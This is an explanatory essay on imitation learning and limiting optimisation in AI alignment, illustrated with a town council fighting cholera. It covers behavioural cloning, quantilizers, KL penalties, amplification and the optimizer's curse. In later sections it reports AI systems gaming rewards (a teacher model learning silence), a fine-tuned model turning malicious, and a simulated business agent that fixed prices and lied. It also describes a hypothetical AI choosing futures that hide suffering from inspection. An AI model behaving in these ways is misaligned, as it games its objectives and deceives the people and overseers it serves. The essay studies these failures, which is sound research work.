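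The council's records could mislead an AI in the same way. If the council burns tar for several days in a row, smoke left over from one day is a good predictor that it will burn tar the next. An AI that learned to burn tar only when it saw leftover smoke, and always when it did, would never start on its own. If somebody else started, it would never stop, even after the epidemic was over.

To test how common the problem is, de Haan and colleagues trained two networks to imitate demonstrations of each of five simulated tasks, which included balancing a hopping robot and playing the video game Pong. The two networks had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations. One received the previous action as an extra number in its input or a symbol in the corner of the screen. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the screen without the symbol.

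Both copies predicted new demonstrations with almost no error. But the copy that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted the demonstrations better than the other copy but scored worse when it played.

Because the researchers planted the misleading clue, these tests show that the problem is possible but not how often it arises by itself. An experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, gives better evidence of that. Two copies learned to drive in the realistic streets of the game GTA V, and one of them could also see where the car had recently been.

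| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The copy with more information predicted better but drove worse on every measure. The ranges for collisions overlap considerably, so that figure alone would be weak evidence. The table does not prove that the copy confused cause and effect, but a driver's recent path does reveal what they were just doing, and the results match what that confusion would produce.

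An AI that imitates a person can safely ignore the reasons for the person's behaviour only while it stays in situations like those in its data. But its own actions change the situation, and it can then predict the person correctly only if it has learned what the person was responding to. This weakens the main argument for imitation, which is that the AI needs only to predict behaviour.

De Haan and colleagues propose using experiments to find what really causes the person's actions. If the input has n features, each of which may or may not influence the person, there are 2ⁿ possible explanations. They train one network to act under any of these explanations by randomly hiding features. They then test the explanations, either by asking the person what to do in situations where the resulting policies disagree or by running the policies and seeing which earn the most reward.

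On the two simplest tasks, running the policies identified the right causes after tens of attempts. Asking the expert also identified them, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to get similar scores. On the Atari games, running the policies worked but asking the expert did not. Running the policies requires a score for each attempt. A game supplies one, but scoring attempts for the council would require knowing its utility function, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. The method also needs input that is already split into separate features, and a camera image is not.

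Later work looks for less demanding remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with imitators that repeat the previous action. Because the misleading clue is known in advance, the method can learn from recordings alone, without further attempts at the task. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues use the fact that an experimenter can often choose how a run begins. Their algorithm uses these starting conditions to decide which features to hide, and needs neither a reward nor an expert to question. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature that influences the expert. They tested it on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a simulated arm.

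### Handing over when unsure

Most theory of imitation assumes that the AI can start again after a failure. A kart that falls off the track can be put back on it, but a town can't rerun an epidemic. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator for a world that never resets. It learns while it acts, with no separate training phase, and hands the decision back to the person when its leading hypotheses about that person conflict.

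The imitator starts with a list of possible policies for the person and a prior weight for each. Whenever the person acts, the imitator multiplies each policy's weight by the probability the policy gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It doesn't update on its own actions, so they don't count as evidence about the person's policy.

At each step it ranks the policies by weight and considers only those near the top. It includes a policy if that policy's weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. With α = 0.01 and weights of 0.9, 0.095 and 0.005, it includes the first two policies but excludes the third, because 0.005 is less than 0.01 × 1.

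The imitator then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of the remaining policies gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and whatever is left over is the probability of asking the person to act. Suppose that two hypotheses about the council remain and that the first is correct:

| | Burn tar | Do nothing | Close the pump | Flush cesspools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
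| First hypothesis | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Second hypothesis | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0 |
| The AI acts by itself | 60% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The AI hands over to the council the other 20% of the time, and the council burns tar in four out of five of those cases. Altogether, somebody burns tar 76% of the time and does nothing 24% of the time, which is close to what the council would have done alone.

As long as the correct policy stays among the leading ones, the AI can never be more likely to take an action by itself than the person would have been. Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct policy stays there at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also show that the AI asks for help less and less often. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

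expected value of (θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …) ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite, so the probabilities must shrink towards zero, although the AI may never stop asking. A smaller α makes the AI less likely to discard the truth, but dividing α by ten makes the bound on asking a thousand times larger.

Another theorem shows that if the person would have been very unlikely to cause some event, such as a disaster, the event is also unlikely when the imitator acts. This assumes that the correct policy stays among the leading policies, and that neither the person nor the world reacts to whether the person or the imitator is acting. The result holds however bad the event is, whereas earlier guarantees assumed a maximum loss, which could make a small increase in the risk of catastrophe look unimportant.

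Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature one-third of the time, two-thirds of the time or always. This gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible policies for the agent. A client leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Clients wanted a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help at roughly 4% of those steps.

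The theorems guarantee far less than this. The example has 17 possible actions, so the bound on asking is at least 17 × 10⁴² × 36, or about 6 × 10⁴⁴, even with the most favourable prior, while the sum it limits cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. With the same settings, the disaster bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the agent's own policy has more than a hundred trillion zeros after the decimal point. The researchers call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and do not know whether anyone can improve it. For now, the example shows good performance in only one small simulation, and the theorems mainly show that the approach is sound in the long run.

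The guarantees also require the person's true policy to be on the AI's list. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, because any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They think it plausible that an AI whose best approximation of the person rarely causes a disaster will rarely cause one itself, but they haven't proved it. They also can't offer general guidance on choosing α, which should be a few orders of magnitude below a prior weight that the designers can only estimate.

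The strongest protection applies to actions that the person would never take. While the true policy is among the leaders, the AI has no chance of taking such an action by itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that when a person never does something, there may be an arbitrarily good reason for it. This protection stops the AI from flushing the cesspools, which would cause 60 deaths per thousand, even though the council's only reason for not flushing them is that it hasn't thought of it. But it also stops the AI from closing the pump, which would reduce deaths to 4 per thousand, because the council never closes it, though it has no good reason to leave it open.

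## Doing better than the person being copied

Closing the pump would prevent 26 deaths per thousand, but to do it the AI has to depart from the council's behaviour. It is difficult to allow this without also allowing the AI to flush the cesspools. The AI could take the action the council would rate highest, copy a council that has better help, or choose only among things the council might plausibly do.

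### Acting on approval

An *approval-directed agent* predicts how its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking it over at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

a = argmax over a of E[the overseer's rating of a | h]

People can often recognise a good action they would never have thought of, so an approval-directed agent can do better than the overseer would alone. Maximising in the human model has the same advantage, and Taylor thought the two methods were similar. The main difference she saw was that maximising chooses a whole policy by its expected results, while an approval-directed agent chooses a single action by its rating. If a long scheme has to begin with a strange first step, the agent takes that step only if the overseer would approve of it.

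In the cholera example, the result depends on what "thinking it over at length" involves. A council that reflects for an afternoon, with no new evidence, rates flushing the cesspools highest, but one that spends a month comparing the deaths with the town's water supply might rate closing the pump highest. The designers have to say which kind of reflection they mean, and if they mean the longer kind, the AI has to predict the outcome of a month's work that nobody has done.

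Christiano's only reason to prefer approval to plain imitation was that behaviour might be hard to copy. A robot arm can't reproduce a potter's hand movements, but it might make a pot that the potter would rate highly.

### Copying a person with better help

In *amplification*, an approach associated with Christiano, the AI imitates a person with plenty of time and many AI assistants, rather than a person acting alone. Designers first train a model to imitate the person. They then give the person ten copies of that model to answer smaller questions, and train a second model to imitate the whole group. They can repeat this process, next giving the person ten copies of the second model, each of which stands in for a person with ten assistants. After six rounds, if every copy is faithful, the group does the work of about a million people.

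The council could ask one assistant to list the addresses of the dead, another to find out where each household drew its water, and a third to record how bad each street smelled. Comparing the lists, it might notice that the deaths were linked to water from the pump and not to the smell. It would then close the pump, and so would an AI that imitated this better-informed council. The AI wouldn't need U_H or the map φ, because the council would decide for itself how much a smell matters once it knew that smells don't cause cholera.

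This works only if somebody thinks to ask about the water, and a council certain that foul air is to blame might ask its assistants a thousand questions about smells instead. Errors also accumulate. If the final answer depends on 100 smaller ones, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all of them are right only 37% of the time, so the group has to check its work. A million human-like thinkers might also be much faster than one person but no better at finding ideas that no person would have.

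### Christiano and Taylor's disagreement

Christiano's case for imitation, in the comments on Taylor's post, makes the most sense with this kind of help. It depends on people coming to model the world as well as the AI does, and then being able to plan as well as it does.

The step from understanding to planning is questionable. In Taylor's example of Boolean satisfiability, a person understands what the formula requires but still can't find a solution. Christiano could answer that a person with a computer would run a search program, and that an AI copying this person would run it too. That seems right if the person knows which program to run and can check the result. The earlier step is the claim that people with enough help could come to understand whatever the AI understands. This is harder to assess, and nothing in the exchange establishes it.

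Christiano also doubted that work on matching concepts between world models would help with inferring people's goals. The ways he knew to avoid inferring goals relied only on human behaviour, so they avoided the matching problem too. Taylor mostly accepted this but argued for continuing the work because even a limited solution could help people build an AI for concrete physical tasks. She thought a few researchers might, within a few years, produce useful models of an AI that keeps a goal such as making diamonds while its understanding of physics changes. For values in general, her best idea was a version of maximising in the human model that also used the AI's predictions.

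Christiano was betting that people could come to understand what the AI understands, and Taylor that researchers could build at least a partial translation between the two world models. Which bet is better depends partly on how much time there is. If the council needs ten years to learn bacteriology, amplification can't help it this week unless the AI can predict what the council would conclude after those ten years.

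### Choosing from the better half

Another approach is to limit how hard the AI optimises, without changing the person's understanding. Taylor proposed this in a paper on "quantilizers", which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. As an example of what can go wrong, the abstract describes an AI that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A *quantilizer* takes a base distribution γ over actions (here, the imitator's policy), a ranking of those actions and a fraction q. It goes down the ranking from the top until it has collected actions with a total probability of q, then samples one of them in proportion to γ. If people succeed at a task half the time and the ranking puts successes first, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always succeeds.

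Sampling only from the top fraction q divides the probabilities of those actions by q. An action at the cut-off may get less than this, and everything below gets zero. So if Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be a cost, never negative, that the ranking may have missed entirely. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

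expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

The proof doesn't use the ranking, so the bound holds however bad the ranking is. The proof does assume that costs are never negative. *when to use quantilization* describes the original setting the same way, with an unmodelled term that can only lower the score. The intuition is that someone who writes down a goal may forget some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The forgotten failures are then rare in the person's own behaviour, and may stay rare when their probability is multiplied by 1/q.

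Suppose the AI has seen too few of the council's decisions to rule out flushing the cesspools. It gives flushing a probability of 1%, lowering burning tar from 80% to 79%, and ranks the actions by the council's own model. Flushing comes first and burning tar second. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps the full 1% for flushing and 49 percentage points for burning tar, then doubles them to 2% and 98%.

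| | Burn tar | Flush cesspools | Do nothing | Deaths per thousand, AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 79% | 1% | 20% | 30.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0 | 30.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0 | 33 |
| Full optimisation | 0 | 100% | 0 | 60 |

If the cost is the number of deaths above 30, setting q = 0.5 doubles it from 0.3 to 0.6, the most the bound allows. The council would think the quantilizer an improvement because, by the council's own beliefs, the expected score rises from about −30 to −20. Almost all of that gain comes from the AI no longer doing nothing.

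The same limit applies to good actions. Suppose the 1% had gone to closing the pump, and the AI ranked actions by its own forecasts of deaths. With q = 0.5, it would close the pump only 2% of the time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects more generally that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. It adds that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. Finding one action from the top millionth by simple sampling takes about a million tries.

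Designers also have to decide what counts as one choice. If the AI quantilizes each of ten successive actions with q = 0.5, a particular sequence can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it was under the imitator.

### Penalising distance from the base model

Language-model developers use a penalty in place of a cut-off. They train a base model π₀ to imitate human text and learn a reward function from people's judgements of its answers. They then use reinforcement learning to look for the policy that maximises

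E[reward] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π₀), is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) when π chooses the actions. Its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two policies are the same and infinite if π sometimes takes an action that π₀ never takes. A quantilizer's divergence from its base is at most log(1/q).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the exact solution, which multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reward is the council's utility, the probability of flushing the cesspools rises from 1% to 5% with β = 10, 20% with β = 5 and 96% with β = 2. Even an AI that always flushes them has a divergence from the base policy of only log 100, or 4.6 nats.

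The penalised policy depends on the size of the rewards, while a quantilizer uses only their order. Suppose somebody enters the score for flushing as 5,000 instead of −5. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 still flushes 2% of the time, but the penalised policy with β = 10 now flushes almost every time.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when errors in the reward defeat the penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that X exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

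Suppose one answer in a trillion from the base model has an erroneous reward of a million. A policy that gives such an answer once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise copies the base model, raises the average reward by 10. Its divergence from the base model is about 0.00015 nats, so the penalty hardly affects it. It is no more useful than the base model, because it gives the same answers 99.999% of the time. If the probability of an error of size x were e⁻ˣ, the same policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

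Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the base model. They also consider an agent that picks at random among answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, much like a quantilizer with a small q. If the errors are independent of the true utility and have a heavy enough tail, the average true utility returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because nearly all the top answers got there by error. But if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the true utility has no upper limit, the expected true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

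To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open-source reward models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The rewards looked light-tailed in every test except one on random strings, which was ambiguous. They also searched directly for inputs with very high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

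These results are reassuring for those two models, which were small even by the standards of the time. But the results measure the reward rather than its error, and Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. They also say that training might not find the disastrous policies, which are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that a bounded reward would prevent the problem. Their firmest conclusion is that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

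### Staying close to an imperfect copy

The penalty also depends on the imitator being safe to stay close to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it may not be, even if the imitator predicts as well as its data allow.

The real council never flushes the cesspools, but the imitator gives flushing a 1% probability because it can't rule it out. The imitator is still an excellent copy by the usual measure, since the council's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. An AI that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the council, because it sometimes flushes the cesspools. The quantilizer's bound has the same weakness, because it limits the AI's expected cost to a multiple of the imitator's, while the council's cost above 30 deaths is zero here.

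More data would reduce the 1%, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem returns whenever something new happens. They consider an idealised imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the person and favours those with short programs. For any hypothesis about the council, there is a second one that agrees with it until the first June snowfall and maximises the reward from then on. Both fit the records equally well until it snows in June, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to write, the second hypothesis has at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for the snow, incur a penalty of at most 20 bits (about 14 nats), and then pursue the reward with no further penalty.

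In general the cost is at most about

K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d

bits. K is again Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, U is the reward function and E is the new event. The third term involves the reward v that the agent aims for, just below the maximum, and the probability ξ(h) that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers a few lines of code. The amount of training data doesn't appear, although more data does use up the simplest new events. Cohen and colleagues prove that this helps extraordinarily slowly: the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

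No real model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, rewarding it according to how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

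With 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned half the maximum reward because an empty reply counts as neutral. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because after several silences the base model also predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. A policy with a divergence of 10 nats can do consistently what its base model does about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher in 89% of pairs against the 20-nat version and 85% against the 10-nat version.

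The experiment leaves part of the theory untested, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues argue that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple, but silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does show that a small total divergence can change behaviour permanently. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total divergence, the teacher was silent at least as often, although the divergence per word was lower.

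Their remedy is to measure the AI's divergence from the imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed earlier, which hands over to the person when it is unsure. As long as the correct hypothesis is still among its leading ones, this imitator is never more likely than the person to take an action, so any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is within the same divergence of the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, so the researchers couldn't test the proposal. It would keep the AI from flushing the cesspools, but it would also keep the AI from closing the pump, however large a finite divergence was allowed.

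### Whether human-like personas survive

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were reinforcement learners with a penalty of this kind. How human such a system remains depends on how the second stage of training changes the model produced by the first. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model must learn to simulate many kinds of people, real and fictional, to predict human text. In their account, later training on dialogues mostly selects one of these characters, the helpful "Assistant", and refines its traits. If they are right, the trained model may stay recognisably human even where the divergence penalty guarantees very little.

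This account explains why models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious, so training that selects a character would tend to select a malicious one. The same training had no such effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. Researchers also found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls the malicious behaviour and is active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

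In one experiment, however, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. When heads meant the task the Assistant likes, the model continued the user's words with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model was usually close to even. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle whether the model has goals apart from its characters. The model could be a neutral simulator or an alien agent playing a part. Between these two views, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters to keep users talking, even though no character has that goal.

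People disagree most about what more reinforcement learning will do. Marks and colleagues expect that a model can easily fit its later training by reusing a character, but they accept that much more of that training could produce goals of another kind. Systems that learned chess and Go from scratch had no human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues say their account did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when this training grew substantially, but that is an impression rather than a measurement. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement, raises the same two doubts about whether the account is complete and whether it will last.

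Critics doubt it more strongly. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls it an incomplete model of present and future systems and a risky basis for a safety plan. *how does reinforcement learning affect models* points out that enough reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning harder to read and less faithful, which would be unexpected if training only chose between human-like characters. A comment on *the persona selection model* asks what will happen once developers use more computation for reinforcement learning than for imitation.

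A character that survives all this training might still be unsafe. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* questions whether imitating people is any safer than reinforcement learning, since the AI will inherit human failings and may amplify them. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. Like many people, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied to get better deals.

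## Choosing the plan that the person's own model rates highest

An AI that maximises in the human model simulates every policy in Ω_H and chooses the one with the highest expected U_H, even if the person would never have thought of it. Unlike quantilizers and divergence penalties, this method does not limit how far the AI can depart from the person's behaviour.

In Taylor's example of Boolean satisfiability, a formula with 50 true-or-false variables has 2⁵⁰ possible assignments, or about 10¹⁵. Even at one a second, a person would need about 36 million years to try them all, but they could check a proposed assignment in minutes. The AI can safely do the search because the person's model of the formula is exactly right. "And", "or" and "not" mean the same in Ω_H as in Ω_AI, so however long the AI searches, it will never find an assignment that only seems to work.

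The council's model of cholera is not like that:

| Action | Score in the council's model | Deaths per thousand, council's model | Deaths per thousand, AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush cesspools | −5 | 5 | 60 |
| Burn tar | −20 | 20 | 30 |
| Close the pump | −70 | 30 | 4 |
| Do nothing | −70 | 30 | 30 |

The AI flushes the cesspools, and 60 people per thousand die, twice as many as under imitation. The council expected 5 per thousand. The AI's own model predicted this death rate, but the rule doesn't use that model.

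The council has a false theory of disease, but until now it was too bad at thinking of options to find the harmful plans that the theory would rate highly. The AI is better at finding options but still rates them by the council's theory. Searching for the best plan under a person's false model can therefore do worse than copying what the person does.

### The optimiser's curse

The AI chose the action whose rating had the largest error in its favour. This tends to happen whenever somebody picks the best of several uncertain estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that it occurs even if every estimate is right on average.

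Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate w, and the option that is really best b. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first inequality holds because b is at least as good as w, and the second because w has the highest estimate. The last expression is zero on average, so the first is at least zero on average.

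If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the estimate for the highest-rated option is too high on average by 0.85σ with three options, 1.54σ with ten, about 3.2σ with 1,000 and about 4.9σ with a million.

A disappointing choice isn't necessarily a bad one, though. If the options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen. If they differ a lot, the decision-maker usually picks the best one anyway. In a correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are one step apart. When the step equals σ, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54σ. When the step is 3σ, these figures are 98% and 0.07σ.

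The curse does serious harm when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose an AI picks the plan with the highest estimated value, and its estimates are right on average. Ordinary plans are worth 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Strange plans are worth −5, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 10. With one plan of each kind, the AI picks the strange plan about 31% of the time. With ten of each, it picks a strange plan about 95% of the time, and with 1,000 of each it practically always does. The average value of the chosen plan falls from about −1.5 to about −5. A person's model of the world is probably least reliable for plans unlike anything they have seen, and a powerful search will find many of those.

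Smith and Winkler point out that the curse is weaker when the options share errors. If the council overestimated every death toll by ten, it would still rank the actions in the same order. But its theory of foul air distorts the ranking, because it raises the score of anything that removes a smell. A wider search would therefore find measures that remove more smell, whatever they do to the water.

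Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat high estimates with suspicion, by combining each one with a prior expectation. If the true values of similar plans vary around m with standard deviation τ, the corrected estimate is

m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

In the example above, the best of 1,000 strange plans scores about 27. If the AI knows that σ is 10 for these plans and believes that their true values vary around −5 with a τ of 1, the corrected score is about −4.7. If it believes that the true values of ordinary plans vary around 0 with the same τ, the best ordinary plan's score falls only from 3.2 to 1.6, so the AI now chooses that plan.

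This works if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the distributions would come from. The council can't supply a useful prior, because it is sure that removing smells prevents disease. The AI could supply one from its own model, but then it would no longer be planning with the council's beliefs alone.

### When the objective leaves something out

A plan can also score too well because the objective omits something the person values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes its owner cares about. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100.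 Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. But the system's own objective can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

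The damage stops there because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would not free any more attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about worlds where giving up more of any attribute always makes room for more of the others, and where the person always prefers more of each. It has two conditions:

- For every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
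- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, a robot that pursues the incomplete objective to its limit eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below, however low u is. The value of u determines how far the omitted attribute must be able to fall. The result holds whichever attributes the designers leave out and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. If each extra unit of engagement is worth less than the last relative to the attention it takes, more engagement eventually stops being worth the loss of well-being. If the condition fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit without lowering utility in this way.

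The council's utility function includes deaths, so it isn't incomplete in quite this sense. But in Ω_H clean river water has no effect on deaths, so the AI will give up any amount of it for slightly clearer air. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem and Taylor's quantilizers among works on limiting how hard an AI optimises.

### Siren worlds

The council can at least understand the plan to flush the cesspools. In a larger search, the AI might compare entire futures, which nobody could inspect in full. The person would have to judge each future by a summary, a few samples and first impressions. A *siren world* is a future that looks irresistible when judged this way but hides something terrible.

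In the original thought experiment, a malicious AI must describe its proposed futures honestly but can choose which ones to propose. It looks for a future that will pass the inspection and puts as much suffering as it can into the parts nobody will check. If such a future is possible, an unrestricted search for whatever scores best on the inspection can also find it, even without malice.

The AI chooses the future that looks best, which may not be a good one. Good futures may still be more common among those that look acceptable, since it takes extra effort to hide suffering. Suppose one world contains happy people who live as they like, and another contains puppets whose every word and gesture is designed to convince an observer that they are happy. The puppets will probably get the higher score, because happy people spend little time proving that they are happy. Researchers call the second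 kind a "marketing world", which is selected for looking good rather than being good, though it doesn't necessarily hide anything evil.

Whether this applies to maximising in the human model depends on how the AI calculates U_H. If the AI predicts what the person would say after looking at each history, it selects for whatever impresses that person. If U_H scores the events in each history directly, the AI doesn't select for what impresses the person, but it can still exploit mistakes in Ω_H about which events will happen.

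### When the rule is sound

The rule is sound if the human model is accurate for every plan the AI searches. Suppose the expected utility of each plan in Ω_H is within ε of its true expected utility. The chosen plan's score is then at most ε too high and the best plan's score at most ε too low, so the AI loses at most 2ε in true expected utility by choosing the wrong plan.

This condition is realistic for logic puzzles, chess and railway timetables, where people know the rules and lack only the time to search. It is much harder to meet for epidemics. Accuracy on familiar plans isn't enough, since one large error on an unfamiliar plan can decide the outcome. If we count only deaths, the council's forecast for flushing is wrong by 55 per thousand, and the AI's choice to flush leads to 56 more deaths per thousand than closing the pump would have.

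The forum post *Policy Alignment* argues for planning with the person's beliefs even when the AI's differ. Suppose the AI is confident that a plan would serve the person's values very well, the person is equally confident that it would be terrible, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that plans with its own beliefs would carry out the plan over the person's objections. According to the post, a helper should do what the person would want, so in this case it should not carry out the plan.

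The post also argues that nobody can completely separate a person's probabilities from their utilities by observing their choices. For instance, a 1% chance of losing 100 points affects a decision as much as a 10% chance of losing 10. An AI that plans with both the person's probabilities and their utilities doesn't need to determine which description is right. But it still has to identify the person's mistakes, and the post accepts that human beliefs are probably incoherent.

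A commenter objected that an AI which knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, whatever the person thinks of lotteries. The reply was that, by their own beliefs, the person wants the AI to buy if they think its lottery predictions are reliable, but not if they have good reason to think it is deluded. Similarly, a council that trusted the AI's forecasts of deaths would not want it to flush the cesspools, but a council that was certain that foul air causes disease might take a forecast of 60 deaths as proof that the AI was broken.

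### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to search fewer plans. Suppose one plan in a million is good and one in a billion is a siren. A random sample of ten million plans will contain about ten good ones and have only a 1% chance of including a siren. A sample of ten billion will contain about ten sirens, and the AI will probably choose one of them. So there may be a safe size for the search, but nobody knows these frequencies for real plans. A short list is also no safer if another optimiser has already chosen its plans for their high scores. In the cholera example, the AI searches only four plans, and one of them would still cause a disaster.

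A second repair subtracts points from unfamiliar plans. Flushing scores 15 points higher than burning tar in the council's model, so a penalty of more than 15 for anything the council has never done would make the AI burn tar. The death toll would be 30 per thousand, the same as under imitation. The penalty also applies to closing the pump, and to a correct solution to the satisfiability problem if nobody has tried it. It can remove much of the benefit of searching.

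Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more precise version, in which the robot must leave every attribute outside its objective as it found it. They prove that any gain on a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain for the person. This would protect the river, but the robot would have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. They also suggest letting people revise the objective at short intervals. They prove that this gives steady improvement for a while if the robot works slowly and wastes nothing, and if people always give it the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each requires. Their model assumes that people know their own utility function and can see the state of the world. But a council that saw deaths rise after the flushing might conclude that the air had got worse and order more flushing.

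The third repair is to correct the person's beliefs before planning. An AI that chooses the plan the person's model rates highest won't necessarily do this unprompted. Suppose the council gives probability p to the AI's forecasts, and a test could show who is right. If p is small, the test improves the expected score by 30p, because the council would switch from flushing to burning tar if the AI proved right. If the delay causes one death per thousand, the test is worthwhile only when p is above about 3%. If the council is certain of its own theory, p is zero, and neither the council nor an AI that plans with its beliefs would expect any benefit from the test.

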